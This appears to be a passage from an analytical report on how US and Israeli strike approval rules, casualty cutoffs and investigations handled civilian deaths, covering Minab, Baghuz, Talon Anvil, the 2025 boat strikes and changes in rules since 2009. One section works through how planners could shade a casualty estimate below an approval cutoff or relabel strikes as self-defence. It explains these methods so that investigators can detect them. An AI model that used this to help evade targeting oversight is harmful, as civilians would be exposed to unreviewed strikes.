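American responsibility is very likely, but the US government had not publicly accepted it by October. An early military assessment pointed to a US missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Iranian state television published photographs of fragments that experts thought were consistent with an American Tomahawk cruise missile. However, CNN's reporters could not confirm that the fragments came from the school rather than the base next door, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

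President Trump has said it is "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake led to the strike. He has also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of the missile fragments could be AI-generated.

### How the school reportedly stayed on the target list

The allegations concern two separate failures, one in the years before the war and one in the weeks before it.

In 2019, an analyst reportedly noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Other staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Twenty-five senators gave this account in a letter of 13 July, qualifying it with the words "if accurate" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Decoder attributes the report of technical failures to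 the Los Angeles Times. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database and its delayed replacement, did not directly address those flaws and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

An error like that can stay in the database for a long time, according to an official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, after several layers of review, but the entry may then go unchecked until someone considers a strike. The list for the opening phase of the war had thousands of entries, and it is unclear whether anyone checked each one before the strikes. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked why a school had been on preselected lists of "verified targets" (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

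The second allegation matters more to the question of who approves strikes. According to Harici, a Turkish news site summarizing a CNN report, the software staff used to prepare targets displayed automatic warnings when intelligence was out of date. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war. Two of these sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a later CNN article by Cohen.

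Both allegations could be true. The 2019 note would explain why the file was wrong, and the bypassed warnings why nobody found the error before the attack. But the public has seen neither the note nor the warnings, and people who want to shift blame between analysts and commanders have a reason to talk to reporters.

The casualty estimate for Minab is not public either. If the file still described the building as naval, the estimate could have been zero even if every classroom was full. The Joint Chiefs' 90-day rule on old images was meant to detect new houses near a target. A recent image could also have shown that the target itself had changed, but only if someone compared it with the old ones.

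Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Old data would not prove that on its own, because the law requires only checks that were feasible at the time. The senators' point that the administration had spent weeks planning the war strengthens the criticism. The headquarters had thousands of targets to check, but it chose the date of the attack and was not responding to an emergency.

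### Why the Minab findings remain unpublished

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside U.S. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign. Lawmakers said the general had submitted a first version in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a defence official told CNN it was still going on.

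The military normally assesses the results of a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. According to Cohen's sources, staff finished both stages for Minab within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the available imagery and intelligence. Commanders had not ordered that stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from those interviews.

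A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the agencies that would normally carry it out might have contributed to the error. The official attributed the later delay to the number of mistakes, which went back years and needed further examination. The first point is reasonable, since an agency should not investigate its own database, but neither point explains why Congress could not see the April version.

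The senators asked for the full report, a publishable version and a plan to prevent a repeat, all by 20 July. On 8 October, House members complained in a letter (Office of Representative Crow, 2026) that the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility or released its findings. A week later, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect a release before 3 November.

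Unlike in Kabul, more senior approval was apparently already part of the process at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had a warning that the intelligence was old when they approved the targets. Semafor's account suggests instead that reviewers who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Both accounts can be true if the warning only asked for a new check and didn't mention a school. Commanders can order a new image when one target carries such a warning, but they may come to treat it as a formality when hundreds do, days before a war. The number of targets that carried the warning is therefore one of the most important facts the Pentagon could publish.

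### The stage at which each strike went wrong

The five strikes failed at different stages, and several failed at more than one.

| Strike | Wrong identification | Outdated target list | Civilians not seen | Effects the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija | No | No | Yes, displaced families | Yes, stored explosives |
| Mosul al-Jadida | No | No | Yes, families in the house | Disputed |
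| Kabul | Yes | No | Yes, children in the courtyard | No |
| Saada | Possible | Possible | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Minab | Yes, as reported | Yes, as reported | Yes, pupils and staff | No sign of it |

An outdated list also leads to wrong identifications, but the remedy is different. An analyst presumably identified the Minab site correctly at first, and the identification became wrong as the site changed. An expiry date on each entry would help with that if commanders could not easily waive it. It would not have helped in Kabul, where the information was only hours old and the analysts misread it. Said's proposal to have people challenge the identification addresses that mistake much better.

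Weapons can also miss their targets, though none of the five inquiries found that this had happened. On 1 September 2026 an explosion killed five civilians at a wedding in Kuhestak, Iran. The House members cited a Washington Post report that Navy aircraft had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one had missed. The United States had not accepted responsibility when they wrote their letter.

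A lower casualty cutoff would have made no difference at Hawija, Mosul or Kabul, where the expected number of civilian deaths was zero, and probably none at Minab. These strikes would have gone to a more senior officer only if the rules had included another trigger, such as the age of the intelligence, a large store of explosives at the target, or a house that nobody had been able to observe.

Even then, referral would have helped only if it brought in new information. Most of the missing facts were available somewhere. Residents of Hawija knew where the displaced families lived, the CIA suspected that there were children in the Kabul courtyard, and a current satellite photograph showed the school's separate entrance. Mosul is the exception, because cloud hid the area and the families were indoors. A senior officer can order another search or make the staff wait, which a junior officer often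 can't do. But an officer who only reads the file and signs it adds little protection, as the Dutch red card holder's experience suggests.

### Which strikes receive an inquiry

The five investigated strikes are not a random sample, because each killed at least ten people and reporters or human rights groups pressed for answers. A missile that kills one misidentified man on a rural road seldom leads to a published inquiry, so small incidents may involve different mistakes. Some large incidents get no full inquiry either. The House members wrote that a strike on a youth sports hall in Lamerd, Iran, killed 21 civilians on the same day as the Minab strike. Weapons experts think the damage fits an American missile, but the Pentagon denies responsibility.

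Militaries also run most of these inquiries themselves. Researchers writing in Just Security found that signals from commanders can affect how far an inquiry goes and what it concludes. One retired service member told them that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry". They also point out that the usual investigation is administrative, not criminal. The Dutch commission, led by a former justice minister, criticized the approval process more than the American inquiries into Mosul and Kabul did, but it reported nearly ten years after the strike.

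The largest gap in these investigations concerns strikes that a senior officer refused, postponed or changed to a smaller bomb. Those strikes rarely become public, so the investigations can show how review fails but not how often it succeeds. Suppose a general reviews 100 files, 22 of which contain a serious mistake. She catches 20 and approves the other two, and those strikes kill civilians. The public learns about two failures and may conclude that her review is worthless. It would see the same two failures if only two files had contained mistakes and she had caught neither.

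Hindsight causes a similar problem with warnings. After a disaster, investigators search the records for missed signs and usually find some. The analyst's 2019 note looks decisive now, but the same database may hold thousands of notes reporting changes that had not happened or did not matter. To judge how easy the Minab error was to catch, an investigator would have to sample targets with similar notes or warnings and count how many had actually changed.

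## How strike staffs have kept estimates below the cutoff or avoided the approval rules

In the command post example, the colonel could approve only strikes with a casualty estimate of zero, and his planner had estimated two. His staff could have avoided needing the general's approval in four ways. The planner could choose an even smaller bomb, or an hour when the neighbours are out. He could keep the same bomb and hour but assume, without good evidence, that the neighbours will be out. He could decide that the two people next door are enemy guards, so they no longer count as civilians. Or the staff could call the strike self-defence, which may not need the general's approval, whatever the estimate.

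Of the methods staffs have used, only choosing a smaller bomb and changing the hour of the strike reduce the danger to civilians nearby. Using an optimistic assumption, a new label or a different set of rules leaves those civilians in the same danger, and the general who would otherwise have to approve the strike doesn't learn about them.

Strike staffs may keep an estimate below the cutoff or bypass the approval rules because they want to avoid a superior's review, are cutting corners in a fast-moving war, or have made an honest mistake. The records of a single strike often fit more than one of these explanations.

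### Lawful adjustments and optimistic assumptions

Adjusting a strike to reduce the estimate is lawful and usually desirable. It protects people nearby even if the planner does it only to get below the cutoff. According to a casebook published by the ICRC, American and British forces made such changes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq by bombing at night, using delayed fuses, and choosing angles of attack that took account of schools and hospitals.

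An optimistic assumption can produce the same figure without protecting anyone. In the earlier example of the house and the shop, the estimate was 7 by day and 10 by night, so with a cutoff of 6 the result was high. The analyst had judged that 50% of the house lay inside the radius. Suppose she writes 35% instead:

- affected area of the house = 4,000 × 0.35 = 1,400 square feet
- house by day = 1.4 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.8 casualties
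- house and shop by day = 2.8 + 3 = 5.8, rounded up to 6

The night figure is still too high, because the house alone adds 7. But the result is now "CDE 5 low, day attack only", so the local commander may approve a daytime strike, even though the bomb, the house and the family have not changed.

Analysts use steps of 5%, so the change from 50% to 35% is three steps. Two careful analysts with the same clear image would probably differ by one step at most. A change to 40% would not be enough, because the total would be 6.2, which rounds up to 7. But if the analyst put the house at 40% and also reduced the shop's share from 40% to 35%, the total would again be about 5.8, and each figure would be easier to defend because the change is spread over two buildings.

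If the planner had moved the aimpoint so that the radius covered only 35% of the house, the worksheet would show the same share and the same total of 6, but the family would be further from the explosion. The worksheet in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction has a column for the share but none for the reason, so a reviewer would have to measure the image again to tell the difference. The instruction is stricter about pattern of life, and requires an analyst who uses surveillance to change the number of residents to note this on the image that accompanies the estimate and in the target database.

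Investigators could look for many estimates at or just below the cutoff and very few just above it. That pattern would show that staffs were working to the number, but not how, since choosing smaller bombs would also produce it. Investigators would also need the discarded drafts to see what changed when an estimate fell. A planner who reduced the total from 7 to 6 by changing the bomb made a lawful adjustment, but someone should have to explain a reduction made while the bomb, aimpoint and hour stayed the same.

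The US military does not appear to have published such data, and there is little public evidence of analysts lowering the figures on a worksheet. The better-documented cases involve assumptions about the target, the use of self-defence rules, and decisions about who counted as a civilian.

### The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders

Marc Garlasco was the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting at the start of the Iraq war. In Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007), he said that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to personally approve a strike if planners expected it to kill 30 civilians, but that neither had to be told if the estimate was 29.

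One expected death could therefore decide whether a strike went to the President, which gave planners a reason to prefer an estimate of 29. Garlasco described the rule, but his account is not evidence that anyone lowered an estimate to fit it. Planners may have had little to gain from doing so. According to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, the journalist Andrew Cockburn found that officials almost always approved strikes on high-value targets that could kill enough civilians to require approval. If so, seeking approval would have taken some time but rarely prevented a strike.

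The most damaging assumption was that the targeted leaders were present. The Pentagon acknowledged attacking 50 high-value targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. Human Rights Watch (2003) reported that the 50 strikes killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. Its researchers visited four of the sites, where Iraqis repeatedly told them they didn't believe the leaders had been present.

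US forces often located the leaders by their phone calls. Human Rights Watch found that this method could place a call only within a 100-metre radius, an area of about 31,400 square metres. In a city, that area can contain dozens of houses, so a planner might estimate the casualties around one house quite accurately but choose the wrong house.

The mistake also distorted the judgement about proportionality. A commander who expected 25 civilian casualties would have weighed them against the death of Saddam Hussein, when he should have weighed them against a small chance of it. If each strike had even a 6% chance of success, the probability of fifty failures in a row would be less than 5% (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Nobody could have known the chance was so low before the first strike, but after twenty failures commanders had good reason to doubt the method.

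The evidence is consistent with an honest error that nobody corrected. Human Rights Watch criticized the lack of effective assessment before and after the attacks. Staffs may have been reluctant to question a tip because they hoped to end the war quickly, but these accounts don't establish that. The air forces did much better when they knew what they were hitting, and their planned strikes on fixed targets apparently caused few civilian casualties.

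### Talon Anvil and the use of self-defence rules

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that found targets and directed attacks on ISIS from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people. The New York Times described it in December 2021, based on accounts from four officials who had worked with it on hundreds of strikes. A sergeant from Delta Force, an elite Army commando unit, often led the shift, according to a summary of the Times report in Stars and Stripes (2021).

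In the Fresh Air radio interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, one of the Times reporters, explained how the cell avoided the approval rules. The cell normally had to watch a target for some time and then get a commander's approval, but the commander said "no" or "wait" more often than its members liked. They therefore began to skip these steps by describing most of their strikes as self-defence, even when the targets were far behind the front line.

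By late 2018, about 80% of sorties were for self-defence, an Air Force officer told the Times. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, cite this figure as a sign that the self-defence exception had become the norm. If the officer was right, at most about a fifth of sorties went through the ordinary approval levels, and lowering the casualty cutoff would not have affected the rest.

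America's Syrian allies were in heavy fighting and often needed help, so the percentage alone doesn't prove abuse. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes, defended the practice in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). The standing rules of engagement allow US forces to protect designated allies against imminent threats as well as actual attacks. Bryant argued that under these rules distance from the front doesn't matter, because gun trucks may be closing in from miles away and artillery may already be in range.

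Those two examples are persuasive. Bryant's third example is an enemy commander who was responsible for earlier attacks and is coordinating more. If that makes him a self-defence target, then almost any active ISIS commander would be one at almost any time, and the ordinary approval process would have little left to cover. Waldman and Paradis also point out that the US targeting manual has historically treated threats to allies as a reason for a dynamic strike, which shortens the checks but does not remove them.

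The two writers contrast Talon Anvil's methods with a 2018 battle at Deir al-Zour, Syria, where about 40 American special operators held off 500 attackers overnight and air strikes killed 200 to 300 of the attackers. The threat was immediate, and the Americans had identified it themselves. The orders still appear to have gone through the air operations centre in Qatar, so even in a real emergency the operators did not need to act without informing headquarters.

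By contrast, a strike on the Tabqa Dam in Syria in 2017 surprised officers at that centre. The dam was reportedly on the no-strike list, and analysts had concluded that any attack nearby should use only small weapons. Special operators still had a bomber drop three 2,000-pound bombs on it. The damage was so dangerous that the warring sides paused fighting to let engineers prevent a flood. It is unclear whether the operators classed the strike as dynamic or as self-defence.

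Philipps also described a strike on the village of Karama in March 2017. Talon Anvil had told its drone crews that it wanted to use every weapon they were carrying that morning. It believed one building was an ISIS command centre, but the crews saw no movement, detected no enemy radios or phones, and wanted to wait. The cell ordered a 500-pound bomb, and the crews then watched women and children stumble out of the building. They counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured and reported it at once. When the reporters later gave U.S. Central Command the date and place, it said no such strike had happened.

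There is some evidence that the cell acted deliberately, though to avoid delay and refusal rather than to kill civilians. Philipps's sources said the cell changed the label because commanders kept saying no. Two people also told the Times that members habitually turned drone cameras away at key moments so that investigators would have no video. If this is true, it is hard to explain as an honest error. Pilots sometimes refused to drop bombs, and some members of the cell refused to take part in strikes.

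Pressure and inexperience probably also contributed. Operators worked in shifts around the clock and typically stayed for about three months. Bad strikes sometimes clustered when a new team arrived. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, blamed civilian casualties on "the misfortunes of war".

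Larry Lewis told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year the cell operated and reached ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Waldman and Paradis suggest that the gap also arose because the United States had fewer of its own troops on the ground in Syria and relied more on its allies' reports.

### Baghuz, March 2019

One of those reports preceded the cell's best-known strike. On 18 March 2019, ISIS fighters and thousands of family members were trapped in a small area near the Syrian town of Baghuz. According to a later U.S. Central Command statement, which the legal scholar Ryan Goodman annotated in Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*, ISIS had counterattacked before dawn. After six hours of fighting, an allied Syrian unit in danger of being overrun asked for air support and reported that the area was clear of civilians.

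The strike cell's only drone overhead had standard-definition video, and its operators saw no civilians. An F-15 dropped three 500-pound bombs. Another drone was filming the same ground in high definition, but the cell did not know it was there. Officers watching that video in Qatar saw the bombs hit a crowd that was mostly women and children.

Central Command counted at least 4 civilians and at least 16 fighters among the dead. It could not classify more than 60 others, explaining that several women and at least one child in the video were armed. It thought most of the dead were probably combatants, but that more than 4 were very likely civilians.

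The civilian toll therefore depends heavily on how staff treat doubtful cases. Goodman points out that in 2016 the Director of National Intelligence counted people as non-combatants when there was too little evidence that they were combatants. The civilian toll at Baghuz was at least 64 by that rule, but it can stay at 4 under the Pentagon's test of "more likely than not".

The defense secretary appointed General Michael Garrett to review the case. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) summarizes the findings he reported in May 2022. His team examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. Garrett concluded that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, and that the commander had relied on inaccurate data through no fault of his own. Garrett found no violation of the rules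 of engagement or the law of war. Commands had missed deadlines and never closed the case, which kept it out of reports to Congress, but he found no evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

The Pentagon also released new figures. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*, the strike killed 52 enemies, 51 of them adult men, and 4 civilians, and wounded 2 enemies and 15 civilians. Garrett's public summary contains no casualty figures, so outsiders can't see how the Pentagon accounted for the 60 unclassified dead or why the total fell from more than 80 to 56.

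Human Rights Watch's *US* (2022) objected that the military had apparently classed every adult man as a combatant. The figures fit that criticism, because the military counted all 53 men as enemies and all 19 civilian casualties were women, girls or boys. Central Command had said that some family members were probably in the last ISIS stronghold against their will. It would be surprising if every man hit by the bombs was a fighter, though most men there may well have been. Human Rights Watch also saw no sign that the reviewers had spoken to anyone outside the US military.

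Eugene Tate, who investigated the strike for the Pentagon's inspector general, calls the outcome "the standard government line" in *US Military Clears Itself of Blame in Syria Strike* (2022) and asks why nobody acted when the same mistakes kept recurring. Garrett found that reporting was delayed, but one person involved told reporters, "We believe there was no reporting" (Common Dreams, 2022).

Most of the public evidence suggests that the decision to strike was an honest error made under pressure. The allies were losing men, the better drones had left, and two sources had reported no civilians. The evidence about how the strike was reported afterward is more troubling. An Air Force lawyer raised a possible war crime soon after the strike and then tried several offices without success. Philipps said that Air Force criminal investigators told him they generally looked into such cases only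 if they attracted a lot of public attention. That may have been indifference rather than concealment. The full review could help settle the question, but it is classified.

### The 2025 boat strikes

A single decision about how to classify the dead can also change the civilian count for a whole year. Two government officials interviewed for *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) said the Pentagon recorded no civilian deaths in its 2025 strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Those strikes killed more than 120 people. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists" but, according to Turse, has given no evidence for this. If they were all civilians, the official total for the year would rise from 153 to more than 273.

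Some of the dead may not fit the label even as the administration defines it. In a classified briefing in autumn 2025, a senior Joint Staff officer said that those killed in the first strike, on 2 September, may have included human trafficking victims. Experts cited by Turse reject the label altogether and call the strikes extrajudicial killings or murder, because they regard even a smuggler as a criminal suspect whom the military may not simply attack.

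Under the estimation method, such a label would also affect the casualty estimate. A boat on the open sea usually has nobody near it, so if staff class everyone on board as an enemy, the estimate is zero and no cutoff would require a more senior officer to approve the strike. It isn't public whether staffs made such estimates for these boats.

The government adopted this classification deliberately and has defended it in public. That doesn't prove officials chose it to keep the civilian count at zero, because they also need it to justify attacking the boats.

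Staff can reclassify a person without the record required for a building, because the no-strike list has no entries for individuals. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may take a place off the list, and the command must record the date and the reason. Troops may skip this process in self-defence, or when intelligence confirms the building's military use and time is short.

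### Remedies

After the Baghuz strike, the military's investigation recommended high-definition video for similar strikes and required the strike cell to coordinate with any other coalition drones in the area. Central Command said it had adopted both measures. Goodman argues that this amounts to admitting the precautions had been feasible all along. He also notes that neither measure addresses the military's reliance on allies to say whether civilians are present.

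Written assumptions help if somebody checks them. A reviewer can use the notes on pattern of life to ask who watched the house and for how long. If staff also noted the reason for each affected share, the reviewer could question the change from 50% to 35%. But the 2015 instruction lets staff explain the assumptions behind their harm-reduction techniques orally, and self-defence strikes often have no estimate to annotate.

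It is hard to separate the people who estimate harm from those who want the strike. In the 2015 procedure, the analyst who calculates the total also compares it with the cutoff. An analyst who didn't know the cutoff would have no reason to prefer an estimate of 6 to one of 7. Talon Anvil worked with analysts in the United States who watched the same video and sometimes argued that the figures on the screen were children. These analysts were separate from the cell, but the cell made the decision and they could only object, while a pilot could refuse to release the bomb.

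The same conflict arises after a strike. Philipps said units often assessed the civilian casualties from their own attacks, and he thought they would naturally play down mistakes. Garrett saw no inherent conflict in how the military investigates such cases, but he wanted clearer rules and common training.

Waldman and Paradis propose an automatic, independent audit of every strike that bypasses the normal targeting process. They borrow the idea from Israel's Supreme Court, which made a thorough independent investigation after each attack one of its conditions for targeted killings. The audit would come after the strike, so it would not delay a patrol under fire. Strikes that followed more of the normal steps would get a lighter audit, giving staffs a reason to follow as many as they could. The auditors would need video and records from before the strike, but McNerney and colleagues found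 that the office tracking civilian casualties in the ISIS campaign received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones.

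## What happened when the limits were raised or lowered

Auditors can tell whether a staff followed the rules for a strike, but researchers have to compare periods with different rules to learn whether stricter ones save lives. Since 2009 the United States has tightened and loosened its limits several times, and Israel loosened its own in October 2023.

None of these changes was an experiment. Governments usually loosen limits because they want to fight harder, so the number of strikes, the terrain and the enemy's behaviour tend to change along with the rules. It helps to split the toll into two parts:

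civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

If a force goes from 10 strikes a month to 30, and each strike kills one civilian, the monthly death toll triples even though no single strike has become more dangerous. A change in who approves strikes can affect either the number of strikes or the number of civilians killed in each.

### Pakistan and the rule of near certainty

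President Obama announced the near-certainty rule for strikes outside active war zones in May 2013. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) estimated how the rule affected civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan.

Under the earlier standard of "reasonable certainty", some civilian deaths were acceptable, and crews could attack people because their behaviour looked like that of terrorists. Under the new rule, officials had to positively identify the target, and they gave more weight to the casualty estimate and legal review. Approval was already highly centralized in some places. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. The strikes needed the consent of seven decision makers, including the President, and any one of them could stop a strike.

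Raman and colleagues used records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that compiled reports on each strike. For each strike, they took the midpoint between the lowest and highest reported number of civilian deaths. Official figures would have been a poor substitute, because the US government's civilian counts for Pakistan differed significantly from nearly every other estimate (Lewis and Vavrichek, *Rethinking the Drone War*, 2016).

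They dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Officials who had applied the policy told them it began well before the announcement, and a statistical search for sudden changes in the data pointed to the same summer. Their totals give these averages:

| | Before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 106 | 61 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
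| Civilian deaths | 607 | 83 | 7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The totals are rough. They add up to 430 strikes, although the paper gives 351 elsewhere, and 81 of the early deaths occurred in October 2006 alone. But these problems are far too small to explain the fall.

A gradual improvement unrelated to the rule could also have lowered the averages, so Raman and colleagues used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden drop. They fitted one line to monthly deaths before July 2011 and another to those afterwards, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. Steady improvement would make the lines slope downwards but leave no gap. They found a gap of about 12 civilian deaths a month, or 2 per strike. The share of the dead who were combatants rose by about 20 percentage points.

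They found no similar gap in the number of strikes, the number of combatants killed or the weather, none of which the rule should have changed suddenly. When they left out the period between July 2011 and the announcement, the estimated drop grew to about 15 deaths a month.

The evidence for a sudden drop is even weaker than these figures suggest. In the most cautious of the paper's three calculations, a gap this large in monthly deaths would appear by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. When Raman and colleagues widened the comparison to four years on each side, the figure was 14%. They also found no significant gap when they analyzed individual strikes instead of monthly totals, although they argue that the rule worked by changing decisions about individual strikes.

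The choice of date is another problem. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly because deaths fell then, which makes it easier to find a drop at that date. In March 2011, a strike on a tribal meeting at Datta Khel killed about 40 people, most of them civilians by most accounts. That one strike, so close to the chosen date, could account for a good part of the gap.

Drones and their sensors were also improving. Militants may have changed their habits in ways that gave crews more time, and the United States had already killed many of the most dangerous leaders, so there was less pressure to carry out risky strikes. Raman and colleagues reply that if worthwhile targets had run short, the number of strikes should have fallen suddenly, and they found no such fall.

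They estimate that the rule prevented 320 civilian deaths. They matched each strike after the change with the civilian tolls of randomly chosen earlier strikes under Obama, repeated this 5,000 times, and compared the average with the actual toll. This attributes every improvement since 2011, including better cameras, to the rule, so 320 is probably too high. The rule and the caution that preceded its announcement most likely saved some lives, but how many is uncertain.

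### Afghanistan in 2009

General McChrystal's July 2009 directive applied to a war in which American troops were under fire every day. It limited air support against houses, so it mostly changed the conditions for a strike rather than the rank of the officer who had to approve it.

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed about 550 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2008, about 360 in 2009 and about 170 in 2010. Deaths fell even though American troop numbers roughly tripled over those years, and more troops in more firefights would normally call for more air support. However, the previous commander had already issued a stricter directive in September 2008, and McChrystal did not issue his until mid-2009. More soldiers on the ground may also have helped pilots tell civilians from fighters.

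The casualty cutoff may have risen between 2009 and 2010. Adams gives a cutoff of 1 for Afghanistan in 2009, while a retired officer told Military Times that it was 9 during the 2010 troop surge. If both are right and refer to similar targets, deaths from air strikes fell while the cutoff rose, and the restrictions on bombing houses mattered more than the cutoff.

McChrystal also promoted an award for soldiers who showed "courageous restraint" by accepting danger to themselves to spare civilians. Raman and colleagues write that the initiative soon failed because it saved civilians but led to more American casualties. American deaths rose steeply in 2010, but the surge had also sent many more soldiers into areas the Taliban held, so it is hard to tell how many of those deaths were due to restraint. The objection remains serious, because a commander who withholds a bomb from a unit under fire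 can be putting that unit in greater danger to protect nearby civilians.

### Iraq and Syria, from late 2015

Early in the campaign against ISIS, commanders rarely accepted any civilian casualties. They had located seven buildings that ISIS used as headquarters in Raqqa, Syria, but a retired officer told Military Times that commanders did not strike them because doing so would have killed or wounded people nearby.

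From autumn 2015, Lieutenant General MacFarland could approve strikes that had previously needed the consent of U.S. Central Command, and in some areas he could accept up to 10 civilian casualties. One official said such an area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. The argument for the change was that a target could disappear while staff waited for an answer from headquarters.

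The official toll of civilian casualties is almost useless for judging the effect of changing the limits. By spring 2016, aircraft had dropped more than 40,000 bombs and destroyed nearly 6,000 buildings, but the military had acknowledged only 26 civilians killed or wounded in the whole campaign. A senior defence official said it was virtually certain that the true toll was higher.

Airwars recorded far more deaths later in the campaign. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* lists at least 1,470 civilians killed by the coalition in Iraq in March 2017, the deadliest month the group had recorded anywhere until then. It also lists 2,556 civilian deaths during the four-month battle for Raqqa, though the coalition's responsibility for 956 of them is disputed.

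More bombing explains part of the rise. The coalition took about 20 months to drop its first 40,000 bombs, and the United States reported using about 40,000 munitions in 2017 alone. But the monthly rate rose by only about two-thirds, and the terrain changed much more as the fighting moved into Mosul and Raqqa, where large numbers of civilians were trapped. In Raqqa the coalition also fired 30,000 artillery rounds, which a delegation of authority for air strikes would not explain.

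The timing is also evidence against the delegation being the main cause. If it had been, deaths should have jumped in the winter of 2015–16, but the worst month came more than a year later, during the battle for Mosul. However, commanders widened the delegation again in 2016, and an officer used that wider authority to approve the strike in Mosul al-Jadida that killed more than 100 people. The wider authority probably made the urban battles deadlier than they had to be, but these figures don't show by how much.

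### Afghanistan and Somalia, from 2017

In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped a rule that had generally allowed American aircraft to attack the Taliban only near US or Afghan forces. Commanders in Afghanistan could then order strikes on camps and headquarters far from any fighting.

The UN mission attributed roughly 130 civilian deaths to international air strikes in 2016 and 559 in 2019. Over the same period, the number of weapons that American aircraft released each year rose from about 1,300 to about 7,400, according to U.S. Air Force summaries. Civilian deaths more than quadrupled, although the number of deaths per 100 weapons fell from about 10 to about 8.

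Brown University's Costs of War project blamed both the relaxed rules and an American effort to pressure the Taliban during peace talks. The two are hard to separate because the United States relaxed the rules to carry out more strikes.

Trump's first administration also loosened the rules outside the main war zones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the White House declared southern Somalia an "active area of hostilities" for 180 days in March 2017, which gave the regional command more authority to order air strikes. That autumn Human Rights Watch (2017) described a broader change to Obama's rules. Strikes would now require only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present, and top officials would no longer have to approve each one.

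Attacks and reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Yemen then rose sharply, according to The Intercept (2025). President Biden later restored central control much like Obama's, and Trump loosened it again in 2025. Somalia is more informative than most of the other cases because the rules there have changed in both directions.

### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

Within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel raised the number of civilians that officers could put at risk and lowered the rank needed to approve such strikes. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarizes a New York Times investigation of the order, published a year later, which found that mid-ranking officers could now strike a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. In earlier wars in Gaza, the Times found, officers often had to expect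 no civilian deaths. Sometimes they could risk up to five, and only rarely ten or more.

The new limit applied even to fairly low-level members of Hamas, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The Australian outlet Country News reported from the same investigation that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

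The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. A daily limit controls that total, which a cutoff for single strikes does not, and it forces someone senior to decide whether the next strike is worth more than one planned for later that day. American rules of engagement do not appear to have included such a limit.

The Israeli military told the Times that it had changed its rules but had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law", according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. The military added that Hamas operates among civilians and makes no effort to follow the law. Israeli officials argue that the toll in Gaza is similar to or lower than that of other recent urban campaigns.

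Airwars counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in Gaza between 7 and 31 October 2023, three and a half times its figure for Iraq in March 2017. It had published 606 incidents from those weeks and had about 200 more to process, so the final count will be higher. At least 20 civilians died in each of 65 incidents, compared with 26 such incidents in Iraq in March 2017.

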